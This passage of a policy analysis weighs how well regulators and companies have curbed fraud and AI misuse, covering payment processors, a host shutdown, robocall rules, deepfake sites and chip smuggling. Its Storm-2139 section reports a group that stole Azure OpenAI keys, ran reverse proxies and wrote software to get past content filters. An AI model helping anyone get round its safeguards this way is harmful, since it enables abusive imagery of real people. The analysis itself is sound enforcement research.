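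Many victims disputed the charges with their banks. Card networks monitor these disputes, called chargebacks. Visa's main programme flagged sellers with at least 100 chargebacks in a month if these also exceeded about 1 percent of sales. Reimage's rate was above 1 percent in 57 of the 60 months from 2018 to 2022, but the FTC says Nuvei often kept it under the 100-chargeback limit by spreading its sales over several accounts. For example, a seller with 240 chargebacks on 4,000 sales in a month has a rate of 6 percent and exceeds both limits. If it divides those sales equally among three accounts, each has only 80 chargebacks and stays under the limit of 100, although the rate is still 6 percent.

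A fine gives a payment processor little reason to change if it can make the client pay. In early 2020 Microsoft made a test purchase from Reimage and sent Visa a report. Visa fined Reimage's processor, Nuvei, €25,000, and Nuvei deducted the fine from Reimage's sales. Nuvei's risk staff had recommended dropping Reimage, but the chief operating officer defended it. Nuvei processed another $9.5 million for Reimage over the three years after the report and stopped only when Reimage closed. In the study by McCoy and colleagues, by contrast, sellers of counterfeit goods usually lost their accounts within 30 days of a similar complaint.

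The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026) sets out the proposed settlement, in which Nuvei neither admits nor denies the allegations. The order bans Nuvei from processing payments for anyone who sells tech support by telephone or through security pop-ups. Nuvei also can't serve sellers that it knows, or has reason to know, are on Mastercard's blacklist for reasons such as fraud or excessive chargebacks. The company must screen risky clients and stop spreading sales across accounts to avoid monitoring. It will pay $4.85 million, which the FTC will use to compensate consumers.

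*Joint Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson and Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (2026) argues that the FTC should have to prove that a payment processor knew it was helping a scam. The law against unfair practices requires the agency to weigh the harm to consumers against any benefits. A processor that knowingly helps a scam provides no benefit that could outweigh the harm, but one that checks its clients properly gives small and new businesses access to card payments, even if it misses a few frauds. The commissioners argue that strict liability would force such processors to exclude legitimate merchants.

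They give no figures for how many merchants would lose service, and they don't consider whether processors could charge risky merchants more instead. Their standard is still demanding, because it would treat a processor as knowing anything that the checks required by the card networks would have revealed. A processor couldn't escape liability by skipping those checks. The FTC had never brought such a case without evidence of knowledge, but it had never formally accepted that it needed such evidence.

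### Paddle and the search for another processor

Reimage also used other processors, including Paddle, a British company. In June 2025 Paddle agreed to pay $5 million and accept a permanent ban on processing payments for tech-support telemarketers (FTC, 2025). The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) alleges that Paddle processed over $37 million for Reimage and $12.5 million for PC Vark, a similar scam based in India. Paddle ran the payments of thousands of sellers through accounts in its own name, which made it hard for the card networks to see which seller was causing the chargebacks.

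The two complaints also show how easily a scammer or a processor could replace a lost partner. In 2021 Mastercard flagged Reimage's account at Nuvei two months in a row, and Reimage moved much of its business to Paddle and BlueSnap. When the payment company Adyen, one of Paddle's routes to the card networks, dropped it in 2020, Paddle quickly found others.

In 2018 Paddle's chief executive warned its board that if Visa or Mastercard banned the company, it couldn't "simply skip to another payment processor". The card networks are therefore probably a better chokepoint than any single processor, though Paddle's case also shows how a processor can hide its clients from them.

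Mastercard's blacklist is supposed to stop a rejected seller from moving to another processor. According to the FTC, Paddle stopped processing payments for PC Vark in January 2019 because of PC Vark's chargebacks but didn't report it. Paddle had arranged to collect a fee for referring PC Vark to another processor. Nuvei began processing PC Vark's payments in October 2020, weeks after Indian police raided the company's offices. PC Vark's owner was by then on the blacklist for excessive fraud, but Nuvei allegedly accepted the company anyway and kept it for about four months.

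### Whether the payments exceeded the profits

Neither complaint gives the fees the processors earned, so their profits can only be estimated. Nuvei's payment is about 15 percent of the $31.8 million in Reimage sales itemised in the complaint. Paddle's is about 10 percent of what it processed for Reimage and PC Vark. Merchants usually pay a few percent of each sale for card processing, and risky ones pay more. Both payments therefore probably exceeded what the companies earned from these clients.

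The $4.85 million that Nuvei is paying may not be enough to deter other processors, because many will expect never to be caught. If Nuvei charged 6 percent, for example, it earned about $1.9 million from Reimage. By Becker's formula, the risk of paying $4.85 million would outweigh that gain only if the chance of having to pay was above 39 percent. The complaint also lists about $107 million that Nuvei processed for three other clients with warning signs. At 6 percent, its fees from all four clients would be $8.3 million, more than it is paying, though some of those sales may not have been deceptive.

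The amount announced can also be much larger than the amount that reaches victims. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Reaches $16 Million Settlement with Payment Processors* (2023) describes a similar case against the processor Nexway. PYMNTS's *Paddle to Pay $5 Million to Settle FTC Allegations* reports refunds of just over $610,000, about 4 percent of the $16 million. Courts often suspend part of a judgment when a company can't afford it, which may explain the gap.

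The conduct bans could cost Nuvei and Paddle more than the payments, through lost business and the expense of screening. But the FTC has to check that companies obey the bans. In *Plaintiff Federal Trade Commission's Combined Motion* (2025), the FTC asks a court to hold the processor CardFlex, now called Cliq, in contempt. The FTC alleges that CardFlex broke a ban it accepted in 2015 on serving certain high-risk merchants (National Law Review, *FTC Announces Civil Contempt Motion Seeking Receivership and Expanded Injunctive Relief*, 2026).

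Case records are good evidence of how a scam reached the card networks, what a regulator could prove and what the company agreed to pay. They are much weaker evidence of how much fraud a case prevented. Reimage closed in 2023 after learning that the FTC was investigating it, so the later cases against Paddle and Nuvei could not reduce its sales. Those cases could only prevent fraud by keeping Paddle and Nuvei away from similar scams or by making other processors more careful, and there seem to be no measurements of either effect.

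### 3FN, a host shut down by court order

The FTC's case against the hosting company 3FN, legally named Pricewert, is more informative because researchers were counting spam when the company lost its connections. The FTC sued in June 2009 without warning the company. According to the FTC, a federal court then ordered the networks and data centres serving 3FN to cut off service.

The FTC had to show that 3FN was more than a careless host. In a presentation, the FTC (2010) called the company's chat logs "arguably the most important evidence in the case". In the logs, senior employees and botnet operators discussed how to configure the operators' botnets. NASA investigators had come across 3FN while tracing a break-in at their agency. The Shadowserver Foundation found 4,576 distinct malicious programs that were controlled by servers at 3FN. The FTC (2010) announced that in 2010 the court made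 the shutdown permanent, appointed a receiver to sell the equipment and ordered the operation to hand over $1.08 million.

3FN had hosted most or all of the command servers of Cutwail, a large spam botnet. Spamhaus' *Impact on Cutwail of 3FN shutdown* (2009) reports that after the shutdown, spam from the newer version of Cutwail collapsed and twice stopped for more than eight hours. Within about a week it was back to a quarter of its former volume because the operators had set up servers at other hosts. Spam from the older version also fell and had not begun to recover.

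The Pricewert shutdown had only a small, brief effect on total spam. SC Magazine's *Pricewert shutdown brought only short-lived drop in spam* reports that one security company measured a 15 percent fall, which disappeared within about a week. An analyst at the company said that spam could change by as much in a day. Symantec saw no fall. In its data, Cutwail accounted for only 8 percent of known botnet traffic, so even removing it permanently would have made little difference to the total.

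The court had complete control over 3FN, but 3FN's customers could rent servers elsewhere. Symantec saw 379 malicious domains move to other hosts shortly after the shutdown. In its presentation, the FTC acknowledged that shutting down such companies had proved "a temporary fix". The case permanently removed a host that had protected criminals. It may also have warned other hosts, but the spam figures can't show whether it did.

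### Robocalls and the provider database

American telephone companies have duties that apply before anyone sues them. A robocall is an automatically dialled call that usually plays a recorded message. Many robocalls, such as appointment reminders, are lawful, but scammers use them to reach huge numbers of people, often displaying a false caller number.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, requires them to use a system called STIR/SHAKEN on the internet-based parts of their networks. The company where a call starts attaches a digital signature that indicates how sure the company is that the caller has the right to use the displayed number. The recipient's company checks the signature. As with email authentication, a valid signature shows who vouched for the call, but the caller may still be a scammer. Older parts of the telephone network can't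 carry the signature.

Providers must also describe their precautions against illegal robocalls in the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database. Other providers may accept calls only from companies listed there (FCC, 2026). A company the FCC removes is "effectively disconnected from the U.S. phone network", according to a law firm's summary, *FCC Enforcement Action Removes Over 1,200 Providers from Robocall Mitigation Database* (2025). The FCC can therefore block a foreign scammer's route into the country without finding the scammer.

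In December 2024 the FCC told 2,411 providers to correct their filings or explain why they should stay in the database. It removed 185 providers on 6 August 2025 and over 1,200 more on 25 August. Removed providers can return only with the FCC's approval. When the FCC (2026) removed 14 more companies on 2 September 2026, it gave other providers two days to start blocking calls from those companies.

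The number of robocalls has changed much less. YouMail, which makes a call-blocking app, estimates that there were between 50 and 55 billion a year for five years, according to Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing*. Volume was already falling before the removals in August 2025, in a decline that began after April, according to YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Under 3.8 Billion Robocalls in October 2025* (2025). It reached its low point in October and then rose again.

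Robocalls vary with the season, so the best simple comparison is between the same month in different years. ConsumerAffairs' *US robocall volume reaches one-year high in July* (2026) reports that Americans received 4.35 billion robocalls in July 2026, almost the same as in July 2025, the month before the removals. There was some improvement over a longer period. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026) reports 48.7 billion in the 12 months to June 2026, the lowest 12-month total since November 2022. These totals include lawful calls, and telemarketing and suspected scams made up only 49 percent of the calls in July 2026.

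Complaints suggest more progress. The FTC received about 3.4 million robocall complaints in fiscal year 2021 and 1.1 million in 2024, a fall of about two-thirds. Scam calls may have become a smaller share of the total. But phones now label or silence many suspicious calls, and some people have probably given up complaining, so complaints could have fallen even if scammers made as many calls as before.

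The mass removals may have had little effect because the FCC chose the companies for their deficient filings, and some may have carried few illegal calls. The operator of a removed company might also register a new one. In July 2026 the FCC voted on proposals to make it harder for bad actors to get into the database (FCC, 2026). If registering again remains easy, removal will hinder a dishonest provider little more than losing a domain name hinders a spammer.

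### Lawful customers who lose service

An honest telephone company with a faulty filing also loses its connection if the FCC removes it, and its customers have to find another provider. Shutting down a host can have a similar effect. Lauren Weinstein wrote in a mailing-list post about the 3FN case that the court order had apparently taken down more than 15,000 websites, but did not say how many were lawful.

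Payment companies often judge a seller by its industry or its history. The FTC's Nuvei complaint describes a European bank that rejected one processor's applications partly because the bank associated all remote computer repair with fraud and chargebacks. That processor did have dubious clients, but a bank could refuse an honest repair business for the same reason. Mastercard's blacklist can include merchants whose accounts were closed because of bankruptcy, and processors routinely reject anyone on it. The proposed Nuvei order is narrower, covering only merchants blacklisted for reasons such as fraud, but its ban on tech-support telemarketing applies to honest sellers too.

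Companies sometimes withdraw a whole service when their liability increases. In March 2018, after Congress voted to reduce websites' immunity for content that promotes prostitution or sex trafficking, Craigslist closed its American personal ads, including ordinary dating ads. Banks' fear of penalties for handling terrorist money has caused similar problems for charities. In a 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network, about two-thirds of American non-profits working abroad reported difficulties with financial services. Delayed transfers were more common than closed accounts.

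These examples support Ferguson and Meador's concern that liability can lead companies to turn away lawful customers. A knowledge requirement may not solve the problem, because a company that fears an expensive investigation may still refuse anyone who looks risky. To compare the standards properly, a regulator would also need to know how many lawful customers lose service for each fraud prevented, which these examples don't show.

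### Makers of connected devices

Laws for makers of connected devices have much less of a track record than the robocall rules. They address the risk that a camera or router with a weak password can be infected again after a takedown.

Since 29 April 2024, Britain has banned the sale of consumer devices that share a default password. Each device needs its own password, or the owner has to set one. Manufacturers must also say how long they will provide security updates, and must give people a way to report flaws. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Violations should be easy to detect, because an inspector can buy two copies of a device and compare their passwords.

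Nobody seems to have published measurements of whether fewer British devices have joined botnets because of the law. Any effect would take time, because the law doesn't change devices already in people's homes. If owners replace 15 percent of their devices each year, only about a third would be new after two and a half years. Better passwords also don't stop malware that uses other flaws, as Mozi does. And infected devices in countries without such a law could still attack victims in Britain.

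The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers a wider range of products, including software. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any flaw in their products that they know attackers are exploiting, as well as severe security incidents. They must send a first warning within 24 hours and more details within 72, even for products already on the market. These reports could help defenders act sooner, but less than three months of them is too little to show whether they do. The Act's main requirements, such as secure default settings and security updates, don't apply until December 2027.

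The EU's revised Product Liability Directive lets injured people claim compensation themselves instead of relying on a regulator. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so it has no cases yet. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, explicitly including software, and a lack of necessary security updates can count as a defect. The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and that the defect caused the damage, though courts can presume some of this in technically complex cases.

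Strict liability is easier to justify here than for payment processors, because a manufacturer controls its product's security while a processor can only watch what its clients do. But the directive covers only harm to people, such as injury, damaged property and the loss of private data, and not purely financial losses. If hijacked cameras knock a shop's website offline for a day, the shop generally can't use the directive to recover its lost sales from the camera maker, and the camera's owner may have suffered no damage. So for many botnet attacks, the new liability will probably give manufacturers little extra reason to secure their devices.

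## Enforcement so far against misuse of AI services

Companies and governments have recently begun to use lawsuits, domain seizures, account closures and payment pressure against people who misuse AI services. Most of the information about these efforts comes from the enforcers.

### Storm-2139 and stolen access

Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service lets business customers use OpenAI's models, including the image generator DALL-E, in their own software. The software sends a key, which works like a password, with each request. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that members of a group the company calls Storm-2139 obtained customers' keys, wrote software to get round the service's filters, and ran reverse proxies, servers that accept a user's request and pass it on under a stolen key. It also alleges that users made thousands of harmful images this way, including sexual images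 of celebrities.

Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024, and the judge let it seize a website the group relied on. CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures* reports that Microsoft redirected the domain name to a sinkhole and got permission to start gathering evidence early. Most of the defendants it later identified lived abroad, but the complaint gives as one reason for the court's jurisdiction that the organisations that run the .org and .net domains are in Reston, Virginia.

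In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names because of possible criminal investigations, and it dropped its civil claims against one of them for the same reason. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) reports that after the seizure, suspected members of the group emailed the company's lawyers to blame one another, and people in the group's channels posted the lawyers' personal details. Microsoft took this as evidence of deterrence, though people who fear exposure may still carry on under new names.

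Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* says the seizure "severed the group's revenue streams" but gives no figures. It reports more specific results for some other cases. Fraudulent sign-ups fell by about 60 percent after Microsoft acted against Storm-1152, a group that sold fake Microsoft accounts. An Egyptian court later jailed members of a third group, which sold phishing kits. No arrest or final judgment in the Storm-2139 case seems to have become public.

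Other people continued to sell stolen AI access. *LLMjacking* (Morin, 2026) describes a commercial market by early 2026, including one marketplace that advertised on Telegram and Discord and accepted PayPal and cryptocurrency. Hackread's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* reports that Pillar Security recorded about 35,000 attack sessions from that operation in December 2025 and January 2026. No comparable count exists from before the Microsoft seizure, so we can't tell from these figures whether the seizure slowed the trade.

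A provider can cancel a stolen key, but the thief can easily replace it as long as other customers leave theirs exposed. The marketplace's PayPal account may be a better target, since DDoS-for-hire services were hurt when their PayPal accounts were frequently closed.

### Account bans

AI companies can close an account without going to court. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. A network may be a few people or a large organisation, so this number doesn't show how many users OpenAI banned or how much harm they were doing. Google's November 2025 threat report also describes disabling accounts but gives no total.

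Detection usually starts with software that flags suspicious requests. Investigators then look for related accounts, such as those that share internet addresses or payment details. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that it had banned a criminal who used its Claude models to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. That November it described a spying campaign against about 30 targets, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic spent about ten days investigating and banned accounts as it found them. In both cases the attackers had already broken into some of their targets.

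Some banned users come back. OpenAI's October 2025 report includes new activity by Stop News, a Russian influence operation that the company had banned and described a year earlier. OpenAI also found people using ChatGPT alongside other companies' models, so a ban by one provider may remove only one of several tools.

The clearest evidence that closed accounts are cheap to replace comes from Anthropic, which in February 2026 accused three Chinese AI companies of using Claude's answers to train their own models. Anthropic said the companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and that one reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic closed. Most criminals lack the resources of an AI company, but they can buy access from the same kind of reseller.

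Faster detection would make it more expensive for scammers to replace banned accounts. If a new account costs $5 and the provider takes a month to find each one, a scammer spends $5 a month, which rises to about $150 if the provider takes only a day. AI companies could publish the average life of the accounts they ban, as the PayPal study did for DDoS-for-hire services, and the share of banned users they later recognise under another name.

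Outsiders can't check the companies' reports, because only the provider sees the conversations. The reports can't include misuse that nobody detected, and they contain little information about lawful users banned by mistake. A company also has a commercial reason to present its detection as effective.

### The fake Biden call

Banning an account doesn't stop its owner from continuing elsewhere, and American authorities have struggled to punish even a man who admitted what he did. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a call that imitated President Biden's voice and told them to save their vote for November. *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (Ramer, 2025) reports that Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a magician $150 to make the recording with AI.

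On 8 February the FCC (2024) announced that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the existing robocall law. JD Supra points out that the ruling only applied that law's restrictions to calls using AI voices, although the FCC's headline described such calls as illegal. A caller with the recipient's consent can still use an AI voice.

The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) fined Kramer $6 million that September under a different law, the Truth in Caller ID Act, which bans displaying a false number to deceive. The FCC could therefore have fined him even if a human impressionist had recorded the message.

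Kramer has refused to pay. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains why he can do so without immediate consequences. The Supreme Court held in June 2026 that an FCC fine isn't binding until the Justice Department sues and wins before a jury. Until then, the fine accrues no interest, and the FCC can't hold it against the person in other proceedings. The department has five years from the date of the order to sue, which gives it until the end of September 2029 in Kramer's case. It announced an earlier win in such a case against a robocaller named Rhodes, whom a court ordered to pay nearly $10 million. No suit to collect from Kramer seems to have become public.

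Other courts haven't made him pay either. A state jury acquitted him of all 22 criminal charges in June 2025, after he argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national party had not approved it. In November a federal judge ordered him to pay $7,500 to each of three voters who had sued him, after he failed to respond to the suit. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that he refused to pay that too.

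The companies involved were easier to hold accountable than Kramer. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay the FCC $1 million, half of what the agency had first sought, according to WBUR (2024). Unlike a consultant who made one recording, a telephone company needs a working relationship with its regulator. All three companies that the voters sued also settled, while Kramer ignored the case, according to Free Speech For People, a group that represented the voters.

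We don't know whether the ruling or the fine discouraged other callers. YouMail's robocall totals don't show which calls used AI voices, and the lack of a similar scandal would prove little, because such calls may have been rare to begin with.

Scripps News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026) reports that the conservative group Club for Growth asked the FCC to loosen its limits on political robocalls, including those with AI voices, so that it could call mobile phones without consent. An FCC spokesperson told Reuters there were "zero plans" to act on the request, according to Token Runner's *Robocalls Before the Midterms* (2026).

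### Websites and apps that make sexual images

Services that turn an ordinary photo into a fake nude are easy to find because they advertise to the public. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 such websites. The Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney’s lawsuit* (2024) reports that the sites had received more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year.

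Finding the owners was harder. ABC7 News' *SF shuts down 10 of the world's most-visited websites* reports that the city traced some of them by contacting companies they relied on, such as search engines and payment services. One operator, Briver, accepted a permanent injunction and a $100,000 penalty, according to Daily Journal's *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case* (2025). Chiu later told Indicator, a publication about online deception, that the city had served eight defendants, had settled with two and expected to win by default against at least three more.

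By then 11 of the websites had shut down, "at least in California". Roughly seven in eight Americans live in other states, so a site that blocks only Californian visitors could keep most of its customers. Californians could also get round the block by hiding their location.

We can't tell from the later traffic figures whether use fell, because they count visitors and the city had counted visits. In July 2025 Indicator estimated that 85 of these websites had an average of 18.5 million visitors a month. If each visitor came 1.5 times a month, the 85 sites had about 28 million monthly visits, fewer than the 16 sites in the lawsuit had received a year earlier. If each came twice, they had 37 million, which is more. A proper comparison would follow the same measure for the sued websites and their competitors, so that it could also detect customers who switched.

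Advertising looked like a chokepoint for at least one service. Crush AI received roughly 90 percent of its traffic from Facebook and Instagram, according to Alexios Mantzarlis, a researcher who had counted more than 8,000 of its adverts there in two weeks. In June 2025 Meta, which owns both platforms, sued Crush AI's developer in Hong Kong to stop it from advertising. Meta's own rules already allowed it to reject the adverts, but the developer had repeatedly evaded Meta's review. It isn't clear whether the lawsuit reduced Crush AI's traffic.

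Apple and Google have similar control over apps. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 47 apps in Apple's store and 55 in Google's that could undress people in photographs. The apps had about 705 million downloads in total, but many were general image editors, so most of those downloads may have had nothing to do with fake nudes. Apple removed 28 apps and Google suspended some of those in its store, but Apple let two return after their developers submitted new versions. Apple and Google had approved all of these apps and earn commission on many sales, so they may need outside pressure to keep looking for them.

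Pressure from payment companies led to a bigger change at Civitai, a website where people share image-generating models. In May 2025 its card processor withdrew over the site's explicit content. That same month Civitai banned all models and images of real people, citing this pressure and new laws. The ban was broad enough to cover harmless portraits and satire.

One of those laws was the Take It Down Act, which the United States adopted in May 2025. It makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images, including realistic fakes, without consent. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that mainly host users' posts have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The FTC can seek fines from platforms that fail to comply.

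The Act avoids one problem that victims face in suing the makers of these tools. As San Francisco's chief deputy city attorney told the Los Angeles Times, the images carry no marks identifying the website that made them. A removal request only has to identify the image. But the Act doesn't ban making a fake nude of an adult or offering the software, so it can't stop someone from creating an image and sharing it privately.

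Platforms may also remove too much. A platform can be fined for leaving up an unlawful image, but the Act protects it if it takes down a lawful one in good faith. A moderator with 48 hours to decide will often find removal safer, which is consistent with Hamdani's argument about liable intermediaries.

Counts of removed images won't show whether the Act works, because they could rise either as more victims learn about the procedure or as people post more fakes. Surveys are more promising. Thorn, a child-protection organisation, surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 in late 2024, and 6 percent said someone had made a deepfake nude of them. With samples of that size, a later survey could reliably detect only a change of about two percentage points or more. It would also need questions about recent incidents, because people who were victims in 2024 would still answer yes if asked about their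 whole lives.

### The cases and the six properties

| Action | Properties present | Weak or missing | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-2139 lawsuit | Legal reach over domain names, Microsoft's incentive | Costly replacement, reach over people abroad | A seized website, no measured fall in misuse |
| Account bans | Contractual reach, repeated enforcement | Costly replacement, detection by outsiders | Counts of bans, some users returned |
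| Action over the fake Biden call | Reach over telephone companies | Ability to collect from the caller | Companies paid, no data on similar calls |
| San Francisco's lawsuit | Cheap detection | Reach over foreign operators, costly replacement | Sites closed or blocked, no comparable traffic data |
| Meta's lawsuit and app removals | Concentration, contractual reach | Incentive to keep checking | Apps removed, no measured fall in use |
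| Card pressure on Civitai | Costly replacement, an incentive to comply | Control over copies | A ban across the whole site |
| Take It Down Act | Reach over large platforms, an incentive to comply | Reach over private sharing and foreign sites | Too recent to judge |

Most of these actions targeted something easy to replace, such as a key, an account or a website. Civitai would lose much more if it couldn't take card payments, which probably explains why it changed its rules for everyone. But it could remove the banned models only from its own site.

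### Movement to open-weight models

Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Users don't need an account that a company could close, and nobody can recall downloaded copies. Critics of access controls argue that bans drive people to these models, where no provider can see what they are doing.

Events after Civitai's ban support this objection. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), by Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, had found almost 35,000 downloadable models for imitating particular people, most of them on Civitai. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times. In July 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of Civitai's models of real people to Hugging Face, another site for sharing AI models.

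Those two counts suggest that about one model in seven reappeared there within two months, although the researchers and the journalists counted differently. The share of use that moved could be much higher, because people had the most reason to save popular models, or lower, if casual users never found the new copies. Anyone who had already downloaded a model could keep using it.

If an AI service refuses to help, a determined user may carry on without it, even before any ban. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that ChatGPT had refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. The user later returned with a progress report, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

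Yet people stole access to DALL-E even though free image models had been available for more than two years. They may have wanted better pictures, or found a ready-made service easier than running a model themselves. Convenience also explains why websites that make fake nudes have so many customers. Hawkins and colleagues found that making a new model of a particular person takes as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes, but also a powerful graphics card and some knowledge of the software. A state agency can easily manage that, but a teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate may give up if the website or app disappears, just as many customers of DDoS-for-hire services never learned to pay with Bitcoin.

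## Rules on chips, cloud computing and model weights

A single graphics card can run an image model, but companies train the most capable AI models on tens of thousands of specialised chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that these chips are easier for governments to control than data, algorithms or skilled people.

"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" gives four reasons why governments can regulate AI through chips. Large clusters of chips are detectable because they fill big buildings and use a lot of electricity. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, for example, needs more than 25 megawatts. Chips are also excludable, which means that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, while anyone can copy a downloaded file at almost no cost. They are quantifiable, since an inspector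 can count them and look up how fast they are. Finally, very few companies can make them.

One Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest circuits, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, uses them to make most of the world's advanced AI chips. Counterpoint Research puts TSMC's share of contract chipmaking at 75 percent in the third quarter of 2026 and Samsung's at 6 percent. Those figures include older kinds of chip, so TSMC's share of AI chips is probably higher. Among chip designers, Nvidia supplied 65.5 percent of the AI computing power shipped in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, and Google supplied most of the rest.

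Clayton and colleagues judged a concentration to be real if it had a structural cause. The concentration in advanced chipmaking has one, because ASML's machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, whereas spammers shared a registrar for convenience. In theory, advanced chips are therefore a better chokepoint than spammers' banks were.

Sastry and colleagues also describe the limits of the argument. A government could hide a data centre underground, and finding a data centre doesn't reveal which models run in it. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given result, and some dangerous specialised models need little of it.

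### Smuggled chips

The main test so far is the American attempt to keep advanced AI chips out of China, which began in October 2022. The largest criminal case concerns servers made by the American company Supermicro. In March 2026 prosecutors announced the arrest of its co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, on charges of routing $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia (Fortune, 2026). Liaw denies the charges. A contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).

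Other cases are smaller. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announces charges against the owner of a technology company who allegedly used false paperwork and routed shipments through third countries. In June 2026 Malaysian customs officers seized 72 servers worth $13 million at Kuala Lumpur's airport, according to the OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026). On a still smaller scale, C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips as part of larger contracts.

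Judging these cases requires knowing how many chips got through. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The range is so wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Suppose investigators have established that 200,000 smuggled chips reached China. The true total is 250,000 if they detect 80 percent of smuggling, but two million if they detect 10 percent. Epoch AI considered detection rates from 10 to 80 percent and took 25 percent as its central guess, partly because of estimates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. That method gave a median of about 530,000. A second method, based on how many dealers sold smuggled chips in China and how many each sold, gave about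 700,000. The overall figure of 660,000 combines the two. Their rough agreement is reassuring because they use mostly different evidence. The first relies mainly on indictments and investigations of particular companies, and the second on journalists' reports about the Chinese market. However, each estimate also has a wide range.

Trade statistics also point to smuggling on a large scale. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Customs figures often differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country, but it would be hard to explain a gap of more than $3 billion that way.

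Chips are therefore easy to count in a data centre but much harder to trace through a chain of resellers. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but when Nvidia checked Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, though Epoch AI considers it possible that none were smuggled.

Smuggled servers can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, though smugglers have to pay brokers and shippers out of the markup. Selling the chips is legal inside China, so the legal risk falls mainly on the people who get them out of other countries. A Chinese company that can't get chips through legal exports may have to pay up to twice the manufacturer's price, which is a burden, but a much smaller one than going without.

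Chipmakers are in a similar position to the payment processor Nuvei, since they earn the same from a sale wherever the chip ends up. One broker's $120 million order was large enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia, but Epoch AI still counts those chips among those that reached buyers in China. American officials have reportedly found gaps in Nvidia's checks on its customers (Dent, 2026, *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*). A supplier would have more reason to look for missing chips if it were held responsible for them.

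### Checking where a chip is

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. A common suggestion is for a trusted server to send each chip a message that only that chip can answer correctly, and to time the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server and can't be in mainland China.

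A slow reply proves much less, because ordinary network traffic also causes delays. A smuggler could disconnect the chip from the internet, but the missing replies would at least give the exporter a reason to ask questions. Enforcers could run an easy check every day instead of visiting occasionally, as the researchers did when they monitored booters' PayPal accounts. The checks would not bring back a chip that had already reached China, though, or address customers who use a chip remotely.

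### Whether the controls caused a delay

Arrests and seizures don't show whether the controls slowed Chinese AI. The servers stopped in Kuala Lumpur were worth about half a percent of those in the Supermicro case. Measuring a delay would require knowing how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without the controls and what they would have done with them.

Good evidence shows that China has less computing power than the United States. By Epoch AI's count, 72 percent of the AI computing power produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. A large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American one. But American companies would probably have spent more even without the controls, so the controls can't be the only cause of the gap.

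Chinese developers have still produced competitive models. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains that they can concentrate scarce chips on a few important projects. The shortage instead limits how many companies can train such models at the same time and how many customers they can serve. If RAND is right, comparing the best Chinese model with the best American one will understate the controls' effect. RAND also expected that effect to grow as training runs got larger, since it might take 300,000 of Huawei's chips to match 100,000 of Nvidia's.

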